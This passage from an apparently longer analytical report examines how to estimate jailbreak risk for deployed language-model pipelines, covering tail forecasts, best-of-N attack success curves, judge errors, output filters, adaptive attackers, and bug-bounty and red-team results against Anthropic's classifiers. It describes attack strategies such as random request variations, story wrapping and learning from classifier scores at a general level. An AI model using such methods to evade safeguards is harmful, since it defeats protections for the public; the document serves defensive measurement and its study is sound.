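More scores make the slope more precise. In the example, using the top 100 of 10,000 queries instead of the top ten of 1,000 would narrow the 95% interval for the worst query in a million to between 3% and 11%. Using the top 100 of the same 1,000 queries would also reduce the noise, but those scores would cover the top tenth of queries instead of the top hundredth. If the tail is curved, the less extreme scores would bias the slope.

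Choosing a threshold is a common difficulty in extreme value statistics because a high threshold leaves too few points, while a low one includes points that don't follow the limiting law. Schwarzer and Niekum showed both outcomes using scores computed from WildChat conversations. For the length of the assistant's reply, the average error followed the theory for a straight tail as they raised the number of scores from ten towards 500. For a measure of how surprising the reply's words were, the average error grew almost sixfold because the wider range took in more of the tail's curve.

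A tester can plot the forecast against the number of scores used and look for a range where it stays steady. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution with a free shape parameter allows for a curved tail, but the extra parameter makes the forecast less precise. Neither method can show that the tail stays the same beyond the most extreme observed score.

### Kinds of query that the test never saw

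This method treats the queries as one population with one smooth tail, but real traffic is a mixture. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no example, while a million deployment queries would almost certainly contain several. The line in the worked example would forecast a worst-query risk of 5%, but the true figure would be about 90%. The ten highest test scores would show no sign of the trick, so a better curve or a different threshold would not help.

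Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be too low on natural prompts. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word for 85,601 distinct English prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast was most too low, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

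This test is harsher than the original one. It uses only 44 prompts, and the factors come from the deployment size that was worst for each model. The populations also differ, since Jones and colleagues produced the queries for each substance by giving one model the same instruction 100,000 times, while the WildChat prompts came from many people who wanted different things. This difference may be why the line usually overestimated in one study and underestimated in the other.

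The direction of the error can change even within one dataset, so a developer may not know which way to correct a forecast. In another experiment with toxic WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst score among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect the scores have an upper limit, so the tail flattens while the line keeps rising.

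Changes in the population after the test are equally hard to detect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries. Adding two queries of a new kind per million hardly changes the population, but the worst query in a million may then be one of them. If a developer can argue that queries above each high score will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for a million queries from 5% to 11%. Attackers who change their method after each refusal can make high-scoring queries more common than any such limit allows.

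### Forecasts for a billion queries

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them at deployment scale would have required millions or billions of queries. They write that "our forecasts could seamlessly extrapolate to larger-scale deployments" and point out that reaching billions of queries requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

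Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion extends the line over six orders of magnitude, using points that span only one. Every extra factor of ten adds the same amount to the error in the score and makes a rare kind of query more likely to appear. The experiments support forecasts for perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained, when the queries come from one stable source. A forecast for a billion queries from the same data depends on the tail staying straight in a range that nobody has tested.

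A developer could shorten the extrapolation by testing more queries. A million test queries would leave only a factor of 1,000 to reach a billion, and would include most kinds of query more common than about one in 300,000. Jones and colleagues also suggest refitting the line to live traffic, so that it reflects current queries and gains data every day. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would then serve as a warning before any failure occurred. Estimating a probability for each query requires repeated sampling, but only the highest probabilities matter, so the developer can stop early for queries that are clearly not among them.

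Schwarzer and Niekum propose the more unusual remedy of training the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On toxic WildChat prompts, where earlier attempts had ruined the models' replies, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with little change to the model. The training needs examples of the rare queries, so it cannot prepare a model for kinds of query that the developer hasn't collected. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of the actual danger, and recommend checking the result with measurements not used in the training.

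### Forecasting across rewordings

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with the estimates for the 7,725 queries in their rewording experiment. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and the other 70% in a deployment set, and forecast the chance that the worst of n deployment queries would exceed a probability τ:

P(worst of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The forecasts closely matched the deployment set results at various values of τ.

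Angell and colleagues introduce the forecast with extreme value theory but state that they did not use its limiting distributions. They used the observed shares directly, so the method cannot forecast anything worse than the worst query in the evaluation set. If one of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the 5,400 deployment queries will. If none does, the formula gives a 0% chance, even though, by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate high enough to make such a query almost certain in deployment.

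The deployment set was also only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and contained the same requests. With 25 versions of each request and a random split, there is a 96% chance that all 309 requests have at least one version in the evaluation set. The result therefore shows that estimates for some wordings predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests. Splitting the data by request would test whether the estimates also predict the risk from new requests.

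Angell and colleagues measured the probability of any harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues did not do in their main experiments. The straight line could extend Angell and colleagues' measurements to rarer queries, but neither group has tested this.

### Extrapolating a filter's scores

None of the three studies included an output filter, but the same statistics could help estimate a filter's miss rate. The developer would collect harmful answers, record the filter's score s for each, and study the lowest scores, which belong to the answers that came closest to getting through. The log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), is a suitable scale for these scores.

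Suppose a filter blocks answers that score 0.5 or more, and it blocks all of 1,000 harmful test answers. The lowest 10% score below 0.98 and the lowest 1% below 0.90, which are log-odds of 3.89 and 2.20. If the log-odds keep falling by 1.69 with each tenfold increase in rarity, they reach zero, which corresponds to the 0.5 threshold, at about one harmful answer in 2,000. From the count alone, we could conclude only that the miss rate is probably below three in 1,000.

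The line gives a central estimate, which counting cannot, but the estimate could easily be too low. Suppose one harmful answer in 1,000 is in a language the filter cannot process, and scores near zero. The test has a 37% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the true miss rate would be about 1.5 in 1,000, three times the forecast. The line describes answers whose scores fall gradually, but a filter's blind spots tend to form separate groups like this one. The method also fails if the filter rounds its scores or gives almost every answer a score of exactly 0 or 1.

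A developer might instead apply the line to the elicitation probability of the whole pipeline, but a line that fits the model will generally not fit the pipeline. Suppose the first version of the worked example is exact for the model, and a filter misses 1% of harmful answers to every query. The pipeline's probability is then 0.000001 for the top 1% of queries and 0.00001 for the top 0.1%. A new line through those two points forecasts 2.1% for the worst query in a billion. The true value is 0.29%, and the pipeline's probability cannot exceed 1% for any query, because the filter stops 99% of harmful answers even if the model always produces one.

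A real filter could also cause the opposite error. If it is weakest on the queries that the model answers most readily, the pipeline's tail may rise faster than the line. To find out, a developer would have to measure the filter's miss rate separately on answers to the highest-scoring queries, where harmful answers and the filter's mistakes matter most.

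## How risk grows when one attacker tries many times

A service can receive a thousand harmful requests from a thousand users who each ask once, or from one attacker who repeats the same request a thousand times. The extreme value forecasts in the previous section deal with differences between queries, so they fit the first case. In the second case, the attacker needs the repeated request to succeed only once.

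The usual measure of this risk is the attack success rate, ASR@N, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer at least once in N attempts. Each attempt repeats the same wording or varies it randomly, and is not adjusted based on earlier results. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts counts as much as one that succeeds every time.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

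As the first section showed for two models, ASR@N can rise substantially even when nobody disguises the requests. The table gives Angell and colleagues' results for all five models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. It compares the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when each model answered once, always choosing its most probable token, with the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

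| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, this is a rise from one request to 56. Rankings from small samples are also unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more.

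### Why the curve is a power law

If a request has an elicitation probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. ASR@N, the attack success rate within N attempts, averages over many requests with different values of p. Requests with a high p usually succeed in the first few attempts, so those that remain are mostly ones with a low p, and the average failure rate falls more slowly than it would if every request had the same p.

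Suppose the elicitation probability averages 1% across requests, but is below about 0.25% for half of them and below one in 10,000 for a fifth. The table gives the chance that no harmful answer appears when N users each send their own randomly chosen request once, and when one attacker picks a request at random and sends the same one N times.

| N | N users, one attempt each | One attacker, N attempts |
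|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 17% |

Every user brings a new request, so the users' column depends only on the average probability. The attacker repeats a single request, which may be hard to break. The attacker's column equals 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for both cases.

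Researchers observed this slow curve before they could explain it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that randomly changes a request, for example by capitalising letters, until one version works. For many models, the negative log of the attack success rate after N tries, −ln(ASR@N), fell roughly as a power of N. When ASR@N is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests for which no version has worked yet.

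*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from that attack to confirm that each request follows the exponential curve. It also proves, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent a only if the density of elicitation probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1). After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with probabilities below about 1/N, and with that density their share is proportional to N^(−a). Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because every request broke within the allowed attempts, so none were hard enough to produce the slow tail.

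### Predicting ASR@N from a small test

Feng and colleagues assume that the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). A small a means that many requests have probabilities close to zero. The share still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + N − 1) dp ÷ ∫ p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) dp

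Both integrals run from 0 to 1. They have a standard solution in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) ÷ Γ(a + b + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−a), which gives the power law. The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so it cancels when we compare N attempts with a smaller number n. The result is what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

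ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

To use it, a tester makes n attempts at every request, counts the successes for each, and finds the values of a and b that make those counts most probable. Fitting the counts allows for the fact that a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a success probability of, say, one in 1,000.

Suppose a test finds ASR@100 = 20%. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts makes n/N equal to 0.01. If a = 0.3, the unbroken share falls from 80% to 80% × 0.01^0.3, or about 20%, so ASR@10,000 is about 80%. If a = 0.1, the unbroken share falls only to about 50%, so ASR@10,000 is also about 50%. Feng and colleagues write in one place that risk grows rapidly when a is small, but under their own formula it grows slowly.

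Solving the formula for N gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. To break half of the requests, an attacker would need about 480 attempts per request if a = 0.3, and about 11,000 if a = 0.1.

The anchored estimator leaves out b, so it is accurate only when n is much larger than b. In the example with a = 0.3, b would have to be about 91, and the exact formula gives 76% instead of 80%. Feng and colleagues offer a correction for such cases.

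### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, combining three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts. Across the 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was 6.05. Their introduction gives the average as 1.25, but the individual results support the abstract's figure of 1.66.

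The baseline put each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so it treated any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Its average error was 12.04 points. This baseline is easy to beat, since guessing 95% for all 12 combinations would have given an average error of about 7 points. The estimator also did much better than that guess, so it has predictive value.

However, the tests did not cover well-defended systems. The baseline's predictions are almost equal to ASR@100, and the lowest was 59%, so none of these 12 predictions started from a figure as low as the 20% in the example. All of them also extrapolated only tenfold. When Feng and colleagues extrapolated twentyfold, predicting ASR@1000 from 50 attempts, the average error was 2.3 points.

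Testing more requests often helps more than making more attempts at each one. Feng and colleagues calculate that, for a total of 10,000 attempts and a typical distribution, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests give the most precise estimate of a. A pipeline that fails very rarely would need more attempts per request, because ten would almost never produce a success.

### Rankings that reverse

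The attack that works best on the first attempt may not be the best after many. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text, initially did better against GPT-4.1-mini than random changes to the letters of the request. The fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The exponent was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

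Comparisons also mislead when one attack gets more attempts than another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 answers per request and the story attack could draw only one. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

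### Hard requests that look alike

In the example with ASR@100 = 20%, the prediction for 10,000 attempts depends on the 80% of requests that did not break within 100. Nearly all of these would break within 10,000 attempts if each had a one in 2,000 chance of breaking per attempt, but practically none would if the chance were one in a billion. A test with 100 attempts per request would give much the same results in both cases, so the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution.

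The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks for 9 of the 12 combinations, but those checks cannot test probabilities too small to produce successes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), who had earlier fitted the same kind of distribution, warn in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that it may not match the true distribution however much data the tester collects. They also show how a straight-line fit to a small test can give the wrong exponent. If the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly can hide a small one that falls slowly, even though the slow one determines the share left after many attempts. They could not check their predictions for probabilities below one in 10,000.

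The exponent may never settle at a fixed value. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 10,000 random variations per request. The local exponent (the steepness of the curve at a given N) rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Under a Beta distribution, it would also rise at first but then settle at *a*. If the exponent keeps rising, predictions based on a value of *a* from a small test will be too low. That would fit Feng and colleagues' results, in which 9 of the 12 predictions were too low.

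The same experiment shows a problem with small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only a few very hard requests remain, the average follows their exponential curves instead of a power law. A tester could mistake this change for a property of the model.

Requests that can never succeed cause errors in the other direction. Feng and colleagues allow for them by adding a share π of unbreakable requests:

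ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × [1 − C × N^(−a)]

C is the constant from the earlier formula. The curve now levels off at 1 − π. If half of the requests in the example were unbreakable and a were still 0.3, ASR@10,000 would be 42% instead of 80%.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a curve of this kind. For a hardened version of Llama-2-7B, ASR@N was 40.7% at 1,200 attempts, 53.3% at 2,400, 56.9% at 3,600 and 58.0% at 7,200. A power law through the first two points would predict about 68% at 7,200. The remaining requests may be unbreakable, or an attack on them may have too small a chance of success to show up in 7,200 attempts.

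### Judge errors add up

ASR@N counts a request as broken if the judge flags even one of its N answers, so each additional attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, a request that never produces a harmful answer still counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. When f is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000.

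This affects the counts at the start of the section. A false positive rate of two in 100,000, the same for every request, would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9% even if no answers were harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited the judge that Angell and colleagues used, at nearly the same threshold. Of 6,642 answers the judge had flagged, human labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Many of those answers came from adversarial attacks, so the figure doesn't directly apply to plain requests. Still, Angell and colleagues' counts are probably too high, especially if many requests had only one or two flagged answers among 10,000.

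Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B 50 harmful questions 100 times each, without disguising them. One judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Another, a language model, also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. With one answer per question, both judges reported a success rate of 0%. ASR@100 was 100% according to the first judge and 50% according to the second. The first judge's successes included some answers that were incoherent or unrelated to the question.

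*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved the random-variation attack from first place to last. This correction underestimates success on requests with several flagged answers. At a precision of 22%, five flagged answers would include at least one harmful one 71% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

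The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may misread similar ones. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge about the same answer several times and counting the answer only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Human reviewers can catch both kinds, and they need to confirm only one harmful answer per request.

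### What a filter changes

Feng and colleagues did not test a pipeline with an added output filter, but their algebra covers the simplest case. Suppose the filter misses the same share m of harmful answers to every request. Each attempt then succeeds with probability m × p instead of p, so the attacker needs about 1/m times as many attempts:

ASR@N with the filter ≈ ASR@(m × N) without it

In the example with a = 0.3, a filter that misses 1% of harmful answers reduces ASR@10,000 from 80% to 20%, but the success rate reaches 80% again after a million attempts. The attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, and the exponent stays the same.

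A real filter's miss rate differs between requests. Its threshold is fixed and it usually gives the same text the same score, so repeating a request helps the attacker only if the model writes a different answer. Even then, repetition doesn't help if every harmful answer scores far above the threshold. If some score below it, one soon gets through. Because the filter always blocks some requests, the share of requests that have let a harmful answer through levels off as attempts increase.

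The filter can also lower the exponent. Suppose the density of its miss rates m near zero is proportional to m^(c − 1), and the miss rates are unrelated to the model's own probabilities. After enough attempts, the curve's exponent is the smaller of a and c. With a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, ASR@N would eventually rise as slowly as in the second version of the example.

A test with one attempt per request cannot show how much the risk grows with repeated attempts. Under one automated attack, the guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested reduced the success rate from 74% to 3%. If every request had an independent 3% chance of getting through on each attempt, about 95% of them would get through within 100 attempts. If the guard always missed the same 3% of requests and blocked the rest, the success rate after 100 attempts would still be 3%. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to send each request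 through the whole pipeline many times and record the successes separately for each request.

### Limits on the number of attempts

An operator can also limit N by restricting how fast an account can send queries or suspending accounts that misuse the service. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which made large tests impractical.

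Because of the power law, limiting attempts can reduce risk only modestly on its own. In the unfiltered example with a = 0.3, cutting attempts from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces ASR@N only from 80% to 60%. The limit also applies per account, so an attacker with several accounts can make more attempts.

Combining a limit with a filter works better, because the operator can use the filter's blocks to identify who is repeating harmful requests. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and the operator suspends an account after ten blocks. An attacker then has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of getting a harmful answer before the suspension. If the filter also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless answers, an ordinary user would reach ten blocks after about 10,000 queries, on average. The 10% figure assumes that each attempt has the same chance of passing the filter, so an attacker who learns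 from the blocks could do better.

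## Adaptive attackers and what red-team results can tell

In the last example, every attempt had the same 1% chance of passing the filter, so an attacker had about a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer before ten blocks led to suspension. If the attacker instead learns enough from each block to raise the next attempt's chance by half (from 1% to 1.5%, then to 2.25% and so on), the chance of success within ten attempts is 73%. The operator's earlier tests would not reveal this, because the filter would still miss 1% of the harmful answers in the test set.

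### Queries chosen to fail

Most of the methods so far estimate an average, or the upper end of a distribution, over a population of queries. If Q(x) is the share of traffic made up of query x, the residual failure rate is

e = Σ Q(x) × p(x)

where p(x) is the pipeline's elicitation probability. The estimate holds for deployment if Q is the same there as in the test. An adaptive attacker chooses queries after learning something about p, which moves Q towards the queries that fail most often. An attacker who knew p completely would send only the worst query, and the failure rate for that attacker would be the maximum of p instead of its average.

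An attacker can learn faster when each reply reveals more. Suppose exactly one of a million possible queries gets through. Trying them in random order takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If every refusal ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 attempts would be enough. A plain refusal reveals far less than that, but a numerical score reveals more than a refusal. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found vulnerabilities faster once they could see the classifiers' scores.

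Bounds from clean tests, extreme value forecasts and the formulas for ASR@N all assume that attackers don't adapt. The other methods have the same weakness. Deployment simulation replays messages that people wrote in response to an older model's answers, so nobody reacts to the new model's refusals. Importance sampling can give the right probability for one query, but the attacker will move on to another.

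### Why the result is a lower bound

Developers study adaptive attackers by hiring red-teamers to try to break their systems. If a red-teamer succeeds, the developer learns that a person with that much skill, time and access can do it. The best possible attack is at least as good as the best one the red-teamers find, so red-teaming gives a lower bound on what attackers can do. It never gives an upper bound, because other attackers may succeed even if every red-teamer fails.

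Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the company's two-stage filter. No attack they found drew answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. More generally, defences that stopped nearly all attacks in fixed tests have often failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

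A red-team test in which nobody succeeds can give an upper bound on the success rate only for people like the participants. If none of 183 red-teamers succeeds, the rule of three puts the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort below 1.6%. Up to 16 out of 1,000 such people might still succeed, and one of them could publish the method. The bound does not apply to a better-funded group or to anyone using a technique invented after the test.

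Red-teamers also test only the system they are given. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier is. Nobody tested Anthropic's contractor platforms for such a gap while the platforms' filters were off.

### From 86% to 4.4%, then a public challenge

Anthropic tested the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in three ways and published the results in February 2025. For the automated test, the company generated 10,000 attack prompts, including many of the most effective known types. Without the classifiers, 86% of them worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the classifiers, 4.4% did, so about 95% of the attacks that would have worked no longer did. But 4.4% is an average over a fixed list, and an attacker needs only one of the roughly 440 prompts that still worked.

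In the second test, human red-teamers attacked an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless queries to be practical. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method of getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for it. The 4.4% result came from a later version of the system.

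The third test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 people who passed at least one question accounted for more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. In total, 13,960 users tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

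The results of the challenge and the earlier bounty are consistent. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in a 3,000-hour test 44% of the time. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty was therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the system in the challenge.

Conditions in the challenge also differed from those in deployment. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a live service. It also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, so the prizes, as well as the extra time, may have contributed to the late successes. The grader also made some mistakes, and Anthropic estimates that running it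 again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

Later red-teaming of this design was more successful. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their implementation of it, and four of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities worked on all the target questions. The finders reported that these four took an average of 27 hours each.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final 2026 system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues report this as 0.00505 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is 1 ÷ 198. A single event is too little data to justify three significant figures. The 95% interval runs from about one in 8 million queries to one in 36,000, a factor of 220.

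The table gives the same calculation for all four systems in the study, treating discoveries as independent events.

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
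| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

A rate of one vulnerability per 75,000 queries falls within all four intervals. Even the difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older filters, it would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two about 15% of the time. The final system may well be better, but these counts are too small to establish that.

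The comparison is harder still because the systems protected different models and the bounty changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000. Those changes probably made participants more effective. Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

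Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define one as a strategy that works on a majority of the target queries in a domain, and Anthropic used the same standard in its May 2025 report on safeguards. By that standard, the one vulnerability in the final system was a universal jailbreak, because it worked on at least six of the eight questions. The claim that no red-teamer found one is based on a stricter definition, under which the attack must work on all eight.

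The number of queries also measures effort unevenly. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average one every 32 seconds, so many of them were probably quick variations or came from a program. Someone who automated the search could add 100,000 unsuccessful queries overnight, which would lower the measured failure rate without any change to the system.

### Hours, first breaks and prices

Hours of work are a better denominator than queries when attackers can easily send many queries. For the final system, one vulnerability in 1,736 hours is 0.6 per thousand hours. The 95% interval is one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours, just as wide as before because it is based on the same single event. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the hours from activity in the API logs, in five-minute blocks, so the total probably leaves out time that people spent thinking or working offline.

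The person who found that vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. This is much less than 1,736 hours because it leaves out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. An average over only the successful attackers has the same flaw, and it makes a filter look easier to break than it is for a typical participant. Dividing the total hours by the number of successes includes the time spent on failed attempts.

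Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest time to a first discovery among the four systems, but this time also depends on the number of discoveries. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution, the quickest of 13 takes, on average, a thirteenth of the mean time. A system with only one recorded discovery would therefore tend to have the longest time to a first discovery even if it were no stronger than the others.

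Skilled teams can be much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic described breaking that model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Both accounts can be accurate, because a specialist team may be able to do within hours what most people would find extremely difficult.

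A single time to first break is a very rough measurement. If discovery times are exponential, an observed time of six hours is consistent with an average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. The ratio of 1,736 hours to six also doesn't show that Anthropic's filter is 290 times as strong as OpenAI's, because the tests involved different models and people and may have defined success differently.

Who does the testing may matter more than how many hours they spend. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, concludes that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. Anthropic's published goals include an internal red team that finds more than all its bounty participants combined. A developer could report hours separately for each group and level of access, because an hour from a newcomer who sees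 only refusals isn't equivalent to an hour from an expert who sees scores.

Bounty prices offer another measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find. If someone claims a $45,000 reward, they judged that finding the jailbreak cost them less than that. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the jailbreak may not exist, may cost more than the reward to find, or may have been found by someone who has a better offer or dislikes the terms. By February 2026, Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. More than 100 people a month were taking part, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company acknowledged that the bounty would work less well if jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and it had vendors watch black markets for signs of this.

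The expected pay also limits how much effort a bounty attracts. One discovery per 1,736 hours at the top reward of $35,000 is about $20 an hour, and the vulnerability found did not work on all eight questions. Few experts would do this work for the money alone. A strong filter therefore reduces the effort spent on testing it, and a long period without discoveries can mean that the best testers have stopped trying.

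### Estimating the attack types nobody has found

Red-teamers usually find several attacks that exploit the same weakness, and the pattern of these repeats gives some information about the weaknesses they have missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next find will be of a new type:

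chance of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of finds so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose a developer has 40 successful attacks and sorts them into 12 types by the weakness they exploit. Six types appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other three account for the remaining 28 attacks. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is about 6/40, or 15%.

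The share of all types still missing can be higher than 15%, because undiscovered types are mostly hard to find and many of them can together make up a small probability. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of undiscovered types, f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example this is 36 ÷ 6, so at least six types probably remain.

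Capture-recapture compares two separate searches instead. Biologists mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For red-teaming, if one team finds A types, another finds B, and they have M in common, then

total number of types ≈ A × B ÷ M

If one team finds 12 types and the other finds 10, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so an estimated 12 remain unfound.

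The formula assumes that every type is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Unequal difficulty makes the estimate too low, for the same reason that two filters often miss the same attacks. Suppose there are 100 types, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 2% chance of finding each of 90 hard ones. Each team will find about ten types on average, about six of which the other team will also find. The formula then gives a total of about 15 instead of 100. The teams would seem to have found nearly every type because they had both found the same easy ones. If the teams agreed to look in different places, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high.

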